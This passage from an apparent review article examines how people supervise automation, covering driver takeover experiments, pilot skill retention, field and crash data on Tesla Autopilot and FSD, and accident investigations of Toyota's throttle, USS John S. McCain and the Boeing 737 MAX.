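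Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise it did not prevent these crashes. With only 76 drivers, the crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Victor and colleagues think the drivers crashed because they had the wrong expectation and didn't understand that they had to act, even though they saw the object.

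These drivers would have passed a gaze-tracking camera's attention check, and those holding the wheel would also have passed a steering-wheel sensor's check. In an ISO 26262 hazard analysis, a failure that only 72% of drivers can handle would be rated C3, the worst controllability class.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, also found late responses. Drivers met three events that developed into real hazards. With partial automation, they began their first relevant manoeuvre later than in manual driving and came closer in time to a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed.

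The evidence on where drivers look and how hard they work is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies of partial automation found a marked increase in glances away from the road, while others did not. Some found that it left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found that workload was about the same as in manual driving. If Victor and colleagues are right about expectations, the inconsistency matters less than it seems, because a driver whose glances and workload look normal may still wait for the car to brake.

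### Shared and traded control when overtaking

In the debate that de Winter and colleagues published in 2022, Abbink predicted that drivers who steer together with the computer would handle its failures better than drivers who only watch it. Abbink also co-wrote *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), which directly compares these two ways of driving. Meaningful human control is a moral idea about keeping people in charge of machines and answerable for them, but the experiment also measured how people drove.

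Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore a virtual-reality headset and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming cars. The computer held the speed at 50 km/h, and the drivers had no pedals. In the shared mode, driver and computer both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. In the traded mode, the computer steered until the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, which is a light touch. The computer then stopped steering and gradually resumed after the driver had stopped pushing for a second.

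In every automated run, the computer steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The table compares the traded mode with the shared one. Differences are in standard deviations, so a difference of 1 is large.

| Measure | Traded compared with shared control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | 1.33 longer | Under 0.001 |
| Driver's strongest steering force | 0.57 higher | Under 0.001 |
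| Number of times the driver intervened | 1.37 lower | Under 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 lower | 0.03 |
| Driver and computer pushing against each other | No clear difference | 0.42 |

These results favour shared control, but the support is weakest for time to collision, the measure closest to safety. George and colleagues compared the two modes on eight measures, for which a common correction for chance findings requires a p-value below about 0.006. The p-value for the difference in time to collision was not below that threshold.

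Reaction times differed greatly between shared and traded control, but the researchers didn't measure them in quite the same way. They measured until the driver's force began to oppose the computer's under shared control, and until authority passed to the driver under traded control. This may account for some of the difference.

The traded mode was also a basic version, without the audible warnings that a real car might give, and the researchers call their results preliminary. The drivers knew that the system might fail and saw it fail in every run, so the experiment supports Abbink's prediction only for alert drivers who expect trouble. It does not show how drivers would do after months with a nearly perfect system. It also did not test the emergencies in which de Winter expects the machine to do better alone, because the machine was always at fault.

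Drivers also felt more in control in runs where they reacted later. George and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may give people a stronger sense of having done something. A driver's feeling of control is therefore poor evidence that the driver could have prevented a crash.

### Pilots' manual skills

In all these experiments, people had to respond within seconds. Bainbridge had also predicted that people would lose skill and knowledge over years of supervising a machine. Airline pilots are the obvious people to test, because many fly by hand for only a few minutes of each flight.

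For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had sixteen airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls were mostly intact, even in those who said they rarely practised.

The pilots had retained the mental skills needed for manual flight less well. They had more frequent and more serious problems when they had to keep track of their position without a map display, decide on the next navigational step or recognise a failed instrument. Performance on these tasks was related to how often the pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying.

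Later work found that manual flying skills can decline as well. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. This is compatible with the earlier study, since a pilot can fly less precisely than before and still fly acceptably.

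Researchers could not randomly assign pilots to years of automated or manual flying in either study, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the results. Still, the results suggest that Bainbridge was right to separate skill from knowledge. Handling skills fade slowly and partially, while the ability to work out what is happening seems to depend on staying mentally involved.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

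Psychologists have studied whether these problems grow with the *degree of automation*. The stages of a task are collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when a machine takes over later stages or does more of the work within a stage. A lane-departure warning has a low degree of automation, while lane centring has a high one.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which some of them had published in 2014. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better in routine work and had a lower workload, but they performed worse when the automation failed and knew less about the state of the system. This pattern is called the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder, and is the hypothesis that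 de Winter and colleagues cited.

A higher degree of automation went with better performance in routine work (average rank correlation 0.51) and worse performance after a failure (−0.34), though the evidence for the benefit was stronger than the evidence for the harm. The harm appeared mainly when the machine chose actions as well as analysing information. If that holds for cars, a display that highlights a hazard should do little harm to a driver's readiness, while a system that steers or brakes to avoid the hazard may do more.

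Most of the 18 experiments used simplified tasks, and few of the participants were experienced operators. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether such data could guide the design of complex workplaces. They then looked for the effect among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, and reported the results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020).

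The crews used computerised procedures to test the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three higher degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse than the others and scored higher on the researchers' measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

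Wickens and colleagues raised several objections:

- The valve failed, but the automation did not. Computerised procedures that keep working should help a crew to deal with a broken valve.
- The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test whether gains in routine work come with losses in failures.
- The awareness measure asked which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
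- Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of touch with the process at higher degrees of automation.

The first objection is the most serious, because the lumberjack effect concerns the failure of the automation itself. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is still useful for a different question, which is how people cope when the machine breaks down but the layer above it still works. In a car, for example, stability control may make the driver safer on an icy road, but lane centring that drops out in a bend may catch the same driver unprepared.

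*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment that did make the automation fail. It had 204 students control simulated air traffic. For half of them, the computer highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close to each other (a conflict). For the other half, the computer resolved conflicts itself. It missed the same six of 30 conflicts in both groups.

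The students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts that the computer had missed, though they resolved about as many of them. A delay of 12 seconds may be acceptable in air traffic control, but drivers seldom have that long to react.

Griffiths and colleagues didn't measure how well the students detected conflicts while the automation worked, so their experiment also tests only half of the trade-off. Because the participants were students, it doesn't settle how experts would do. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people whose trust in the automation had grown were slower to step in after a failure. The new experiment did not reproduce that result, though it used the same higher degree of automation and as many participants.

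Laboratory tasks in which the automation itself breaks down therefore provide reasonable evidence that automation worsens operators' performance during failures. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for experienced operators in realistic settings, and the plant experiment doesn't settle it.

### What simulators and short trials cannot show

In a simulator, researchers can let a driver play a game on a phone and then steer the car towards a motorcyclist, because nobody can get hurt. The driver knows this and may take risks they would avoid on a road. On a test track the danger is real, so Li and colleagues left out distracted and tired drivers, the people for whom late warnings matter most. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, so engineers can't assume that a time measured in one applies to the other.

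To get enough data from a session, researchers also make the automation fail or hand back control far more often than it would in any car on sale.

| Experiment | Participants | Length of automated session | Failures or takeovers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues | 106 drivers | 30 minutes before the conflict | 2 |
| Griffiths and colleagues | 204 students | 90 minutes | 4 |
| Gruden and colleagues | 58 drivers in two experiments | About 16 minutes per trip, partly manual | 15 |
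| George and colleagues | 24 drivers | About 14 minutes | 35 |

If a driver uses partial automation for 200 hours a year and meets one dangerous failure in that time, the failure rate is 0.005 per hour. This is 1/400 of the rate in the Volvo experiments and 1/7,000 of the rate in the overtaking experiment. The participants were therefore probably more alert than such a driver would be.

Researchers can also surprise each person only once. After the first failure, the participant knows what the experiment is about, so later trials measure the response of someone who expects a failure. A study of surprise therefore needs a new driver for every observation, and few experiments have the 299 drivers that a C1 rating would require.

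Comparisons between two designs suffer less from these problems than absolute figures do, because the artificial conditions are the same for both. If drivers in a simulator respond later with one system than with another, the same may well be true on the road. But the 28% crash rate in the Volvo experiments is not an estimate of how many drivers would hit a stationary car on a motorway.

Short sessions cannot show how people change as they get used to a system. Over several months, a driver may learn that the car handles a certain bend badly and take the wheel before reaching it. The same driver may also stop watching on every road where the car has never made a mistake. George and colleagues call for longer studies because even a few days of use may change how people drive.

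## Observation of operators in daily use

Researchers study the daily use of automation layers by watching people at work, filming drivers, interviewing owners and analysing crash records. They can't control the conditions, because people choose when to switch a layer on.

### From the pulp mill floor to the screen

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard, spent several years observing workplaces that were switching to computers, and published the results in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Her sites included three paper mills, a pharmaceutical company and a bank, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*.

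Zuboff called the mill operators' ability to judge the process by its sounds, smells and feel *action-centred* skill. People acquired it by doing the work, and many couldn't put it into words. It became much less useful once they worked from a control room, where they needed what Zuboff called *intellective* skill, which the Los Angeles Times (1988) describes as translating raw computer data into meaningful information. An operator had to keep a model of the process in mind and work out from a column of numbers what was happening in a tank they couldn't see.

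Some operators distrusted the numbers on the screen because they could no longer feel a valve move or hear the flow, as they could when opening it by hand. After typing a command and seeing a figure change, some went out to the plant to check that anything had really happened. Their doubt was reasonable, since a display can only show what its sensors measure. A recruit who has never worked on the floor has less to compare the numbers with.

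Bainbridge warned that skills fade without practice. Zuboff's operators also needed a different kind of skill, which an hour of manual control per shift wouldn't necessarily teach. But Zuboff relied on observation and interviews and didn't compare accident rates, so we can't tell from her study whether the mills became more or less safe.

According to her website, Shoshana Zuboff also coined the word *informating* for the way computers turn activities and events into information. Cars now do this too, and their cameras and data logs provide most of the evidence on how people use partial automation.

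### Filming drivers for a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and MIT lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for four weeks. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues reported the results in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). Half the volunteers had a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The others had a Volvo that also offered Pilot Assist, a partial automation system.

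After a month, drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking their hands off the wheel. They were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The Volvo group had only ten people, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The change over the month is still important because a short experiment would have missed it.

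In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), Morando, Gershon and colleagues at MIT examined 290 occasions when drivers switched off Tesla's Autopilot. The drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving before they switched it off than afterwards.

An earlier MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) by Lex Fridman and colleagues, was more reassuring. It followed Tesla owners who used Autopilot for about 35% of some 323,000 miles, and they appeared to stay vigilant enough to handle the difficult situations that came up. The two findings are compatible, because a driver can look away more often and still nearly always look back at the road in time. Crashes come from the rare times a driver doesn't, and a study of this size can't measure how rare those are.

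Partially automated cars usually remind inattentive drivers to watch the road or hold the wheel. In 2024, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at IIHS reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot, they received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They typically responded within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel, and learned how to keep the warnings from escalating. A quick response therefore shows that the driver knows how to silence the reminder, but not necessarily that they know what the traffic is doing.

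### What owners and test drivers report

Interviews help explain why drivers behave this way. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) summarises 103 interviews that Sina Nordhoff and colleagues held with users of Tesla's Autopilot and an early version of its Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is the more capable system and also handles junctions and town streets, but it is still partial automation. Interviewees said drivers could easily get round the check for hands on the wheel, or misunderstood it. Some drivers knowingly broke the rules, which a clearer manual would do little to prevent. Others used the system in unsafe places because they didn't know its limits, and a clearer manual might help them.

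Mukherjee and colleagues blame the design of the systems more than reckless drivers. Interviews can't settle whether they are right, because people may not know or admit why they stopped watching. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) cites a larger survey of 1,212 owners of cars with driver assistance, many of whom were willing to look away or do other things while the system was on. The paper also argues that the SAE definition of Level 2 leaves the driver with the kind of arbitrary leftover tasks that Bainbridge described.

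Mukherjee and colleagues also describe a study of 26 safety drivers, whose job is to supervise automated test vehicles. These drivers learned to brake, steer or take over early when they expected trouble, and they relied on tips from colleagues. However, if drivers work around a fault without reporting it, their company may not find out about it.

### Insurance claims and crash rates

If partial automation prevents crashes, cars that have it should crash less than similar cars with only automatic emergency braking. This comparison is demanding because emergency braking with a collision warning cuts rear-end crashes by about half, according to research that Mukherjee and colleagues cite.

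IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), made this comparison for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017. IIHS reports that claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower for Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking. Adaptive cruise control and ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, brought no additional benefit. Work Truck reports that claims for the BMWs and Minis were 13% lower with warning and emergency braking, and 25% lower with adaptive cruise control as well. BMW's partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction.

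Three kinds of *confounding*, in which some other difference between the groups distorts the comparison, make these figures hard to interpret:

- **Road type.** People mostly use these systems on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. A simple comparison of miles driven with and without automation gives the system credit for the road.
- **Driver.** Buyers who pay for an option may drive differently from those who don't, and every driver can switch the system off when traffic becomes difficult.
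- **Vehicle.** Manufacturers sell features in packages. Nissan always combined its adaptive cruise control with lane departure prevention, and HLDI warned in an earlier, more favourable report on ProPILOT Assist that this may have hidden the benefit of the cruise control.

Insurance claims don't record the type of road, according to Automotive Dive, so Jessica Cicchino of IIHS added police reports. Her paper, *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), compares rear-end and lane departure crashes per mile for cars with and without partial automation on motorways and similar roads. It also compares them on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers seldom use the automation. If equipped cars crash less on these slower roads too, something other than the automation must explain at least part of the difference. IIHS concluded there was little evidence that partial automation prevents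 crashes.

That does not show that it has no effect. If drivers used a system for a quarter of their exposure to crashes and it prevented 20% of the crashes during that use, total crashes would fall by only 5%, which a study could easily miss. The cars are also old, and the systems on sale in 2026 can do much more.

The claims data also don't show a rise in crashes to match the 28% crash rate in the Volvo test-track experiments. One reason is that dangerous failures are rare on the road. Another may be that the system prevents some crashes while causing others, and claims data show only the net result.

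### What the Autopilot crash files showed

In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Investigators studied 446 of them in detail, using video and vehicle data where they could, and relied more on Tesla's accounts for the other 510.

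| What investigators concluded | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident, but cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of FSD | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or had nothing to do with the crash | 81 | 7 |
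| The evidence was unclear | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19 of those. The average takeover time in experiments is 2.72 seconds, so most of these drivers had time to act. But in a group of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

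Many of these drivers had satisfied the car's attention check. NHTSA reported that in eleven of the early crashes at emergency scenes, the cars recorded hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. This resembles the Volvo result, but the crash files give less evidence of why the drivers didn't react, because a steering sensor can't show whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone.

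Crash files also leave out everyone who reacted in time to avoid a crash, so the 82% doesn't measure how often Autopilot users in general fail to brake.

The 111 accidental switch-offs are strong field evidence of mode confusion. In these cases, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, the cruise control kept the car moving, and the car drifted out of its lane. In the detailed analysis, 43 of 55 such crashes happened less than five seconds after Autosteer had switched off. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports a similar mistake, which Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, described in August 2026. He wrongly assumed that his Tesla's system was on, bent down to pick up his phone and veered into oncoming traffic.

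NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems. When the driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, while the other systems let the driver steer and then resumed lane centring automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, which is close to Abbink's argument for shared control. In its closing summary, NHTSA blamed a mismatch between weak checks on the driver and the system's great authority over the car.

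NHTSA didn't rank manufacturers by their number of crashes because Tesla's cars send data on many crashes over the mobile network, while most competitors learn of crashes from customers. Even Tesla mainly receives data when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record.

### What the recall changed

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. An over-the-air software update made visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. The update also added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways or approached traffic lights, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, according to Teslarati.

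By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The evidence on whether the update works is less encouraging. Quartz reports that when Consumer Reports covered the cabin camera and rested one hand on the wheel, the car neither limited Autopilot nor gave a warning.

NHTSA opened a new investigation, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), four months after the recall. The agency listed 20 crashes and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The crashes show that the update didn't completely solve the problem. To find out whether it reduced the problem, investigators would need to know how many miles people drove with Autopilot before and after the update, and under what conditions.

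### The investigations in late 2026

NHTSA has since shifted its attention towards FSD. Reuters (2026) counted four active investigations of Autopilot and FSD in May 2026, including the one into the recall.

| Subject | Opened | Cars covered | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the Autopilot recall worked | April 2024 | 2.03 million | Active in May 2026 |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 2.41 million, later 3.20 million | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
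| FSD breaking traffic laws | October 2025 | 2.88 million | Active in May 2026 |
| Moving a parked car by phone app | Early 2025 | 2.6 million | Closed in April 2026 |

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains why the visibility case moved to an engineering analysis, the deeper second stage of an investigation, which may lead to a recall. Sun glare, fog or dust affected the cameras in nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system either didn't recognise the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. The two cars on the Chengdu test track also warned too late. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

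In the traffic-law case, cars ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 crashes in the app case, mostly at low speed, and no injuries.

In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Tesla's manual states that camera monitoring won't activate if the driver's sunglasses hide the eyes or if the light is poor. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three further cases from federal records, but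 redactions in those records make it hard for outsiders to judge what went wrong.

### Tesla's figures and its reply

Tesla's website has claimed that FSD is seven times safer than the average American driver, and executives earlier said ten times. In February 2026 the company reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven with FSD in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

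Reuters found that Tesla had compared its airbag crashes with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which are often milder. Comparing only airbag crashes reduced the factor from ten to about three. Even that is too generous, because newer cars of every make have better safety equipment, and the average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle. Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, dismisses the report as "marketing puffery" (Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*).

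Tesla replies that towed crashes are the closest match among the available federal datasets, and that its best evidence is a comparison within its own fleet. *Article 39*, a document supporting Tesla's application for European approval, provides that comparison for North America in 2025. The baseline is manually driven Teslas with emergency braking and other active safety features.

| Road | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles | Major collisions per mile with FSD |
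|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 46% | 63% | 40% to 69% lower |
| Main road | 10% | 11% | 69% lower |
| Busy town street | 33% | 22% | 50% lower |
| Local street | 11% | 4% | 40% lower |

This is much better evidence than the national comparison because it uses cars of the same make and separates the road types. But Tesla acknowledges that it can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Suppose some conditions are five times as dangerous as others, and they make up 20% of manual miles but only 5% of FSD miles because drivers prefer to steer themselves in them. FSD would then appear 33% safer even if it had no effect. Selection of this kind could account for much of the difference on local streets, though it would have to be stronger to explain the whole 69% on main roads.

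Tesla counts crashes that happen up to five seconds after FSD switches off, whereas NHTSA requires reports of crashes up to 30 seconds afterward. In NHTSA's detailed Autopilot files, 12 of the 55 crashes after an accidental switch-off happened more than five seconds later.

Tesla also presents its warning data as a sign that drivers pay attention. Of 513 million lane changes with FSD, only 2.5% came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. That is still nearly 13 million, and the figure can't include inattention that the camera missed.

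Critics object that these statistics measure a person and a computer together, so they can't show that the computer is safe alone. Tesla largely agrees in its document, which counts the driver's supervision as one of the system's safety features. The figures may therefore support keeping FSD as a supervised system, but they are poor evidence for letting the driver stop watching.

Outsiders can't check either conclusion, because NHTSA collects crash reports but not the miles driven. In a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the agency to make companies report mileage, road type and operating conditions, along with the data behind any safety claim they publish.

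## Accident investigations

An accident investigation reconstructs a single crash from recorders, wreckage, software and interviews. It can show how an automation layer and its operator came to work against each other, which crash counts from fleet figures and insurance claims don't show. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that can recommend changes to regulators but can't order them, conducted several of the investigations below.

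For each of the five cases, it helps to know what the automation layer did, what the operator could perceive, what the operator could still override, and which safety check missed the problem.

### Toyota's electronic throttle

In older cars, a cable runs from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Toyota replaced the cable with pedal sensors, a computer and a motor. Complaints that Toyotas were speeding up by themselves increased in the late 2000s. The National Academies recount that NHTSA responded by analysing its complaint database, warranty data and crash investigations, and by commissioning NASA to look for a cause in the electronics.

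NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* examines each function of the throttle control, with test scenarios and postulated faults. In February 2011, the Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found "no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". The two known causes were mechanical. Some pedals stuck, and others got trapped, typically under a floor mat.

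The transport secretary presented this as ruling out an electronic cause, but NASA's conclusion was narrower. Its engineers wrote that nobody could realistically prove such a complex system incapable of causing the problem, and that the lack of proof that it had done so did not clear it.

A driver in a surging car hears the engine and feels the acceleration, but can't tell whether the cause is a trapped accelerator pedal, a foot on the wrong pedal or a computer. The driver can still brake, shift to neutral or switch off the engine. Braking works less well than people expect, because an engine at full throttle stops supplying the vacuum that assists the brakes, and pumping the brake pedal soon uses up the remaining vacuum.

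Critics quickly disputed the official reports. In May 2011, the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies published its own review, *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Kane, Liberman and colleagues, 2011). The most detailed challenge came in an Oklahoma court in 2013, in a case over a 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry that killed a passenger. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, had studied Toyota's source code for far longer than NASA had. He testified that one altered bit in the computer's memory could stop the task that set the throttle angle, leaving the throttle open. Several fail-safes were part of the same task and would stop with it. He also said that this model's memory lacked the error correction that NASA had been told to expect, and that if the driver was already braking, one remaining backup might not act until the driver fully released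 the brake.

The jury found Toyota liable. Its verdict doesn't establish that a software fault caused the crash, because a fault of this kind would leave no trace. Barr showed one way such a fault could cause a crash, and NASA had not ruled that out. If Barr was right, the search for common causes of failure missed that Toyota had put the safeguards inside the system they were meant to protect.

After NASA's study, NHTSA considered requiring a brake override, which closes the throttle when the driver presses both pedals. The override would give the driver back control whatever caused the surge, unless the fault had also disabled the override.

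### USS John S. McCain

On August 21, 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when it turned left into the tanker's path. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured in the collision, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

The crew controlled the ship from touchscreens and could assign steering and engine thrust to different stations on the bridge. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both and ordered thrust moved to the next station. A sailor mistakenly moved the steering as well. The helmsman's wheel then had no effect, and he reported that the ship had lost steering. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that steering was available throughout, but at another station.

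The crew then tried to slow down, but the sailor who now had the throttles reduced only the left one, and the difference in thrust made the ship turn left faster. The NTSB found that the rest of the bridge team wasn't watching his screen and didn't notice. When a steering position at the stern took over, it briefly turned the rudders left as well. The ships collided within three minutes of the first sudden turn.

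With two mechanical levers, anyone nearby can see when one is further forward than the other, and the person moving them can feel it. Riviera quotes the NTSB's view that an operator without these cues "can miss important feedback and verification".

The rudders and engines worked, and the crew could override the system by taking command of either from several stations, but this authority was useless because they were mistaken about the mode. The software's safeguard against accidental transfers didn't help either, because the crew was steering in a backup manual mode that let one station take over without the other's agreement.

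The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and inadequate bridge procedures. Singapore's investigators had already found that several of those on watch came from a warship with "significantly different" steering controls, as reported in Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. The NTSB also concluded that the touchscreen design had made the errors more likely, so a review against established ergonomic standards might have caught the problem before any crew was trained on it. In 2019 the Navy decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

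### Boeing 737 MAX: what the software did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions their housings tend to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail so as to push the nose down. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked:

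1. MCAS could act only in manual flight with the flaps retracted.
2. It started when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, exceeded a threshold. A reading from one sensor was enough, although the aircraft had two.
3. It turned the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels.
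5. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

On October 29, 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew trimmed it back up. After a pause while the flaps were extended, this cycle repeated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew didn't fully counter the last few MCAS inputs, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

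On March 10, 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, far too high for an airliner in a normal climb. After MCAS had trimmed the nose down twice, the crew discussed and then used the two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor. This was the correct response, but the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Two short nose-up inputs about half a minute before impact indicate that the motor had probably been reconnected. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

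In both cockpits, the pilots could feel the column grow heavy and see the trim wheel turn. The *stick shaker* also rattled the column to warn of a stall, and other warnings showed that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Nothing identified MCAS as the cause, and the pilots' manuals didn't describe it before the first crash.

### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

Like the carmakers' controllability ratings, Boeing's safety assessment gave credit for a human who would put things right. NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing used on all its models, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator:

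- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counter it with normal movements of the controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by re-trimming.
- Trained crews follow the procedures that they have memorised.

On this basis Boeing classed unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Aviation practice usually allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. The rules forbid a design in which any single failure is catastrophic, but they allow a single cause for a major failure, which also helps explain why MCAS relied on a single sensor.

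Suppose a false sensor reading triggers MCAS once per 100,000 flight hours, the most the "major" class allows, and one crew in ten fails to respond as assumed. Crashes would then occur once per million flight hours, a thousand times the rate permitted for catastrophes. To stay within that rate, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail. To show this with 95% confidence, Boeing would have needed to test about 30,000 crews in a simulator without a failure, by the 3/n rule for failure-free tests.

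Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it, so the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and watched the nose drop. They didn't simulate the faulty sensor, because the test concerned the response to the movement "regardless of underlying cause". The test pilots therefore got no stick shaker and no warnings about airspeed or altitude.

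This omission matters because one bad sensor produced both the dangerous command and the false warnings that made it hard to recognise. If the pilot is the backup channel, the sensor was a common cause that impaired both it and the main channel. An analyst who starts from the hazard and ignores what led to it can't find this common cause.

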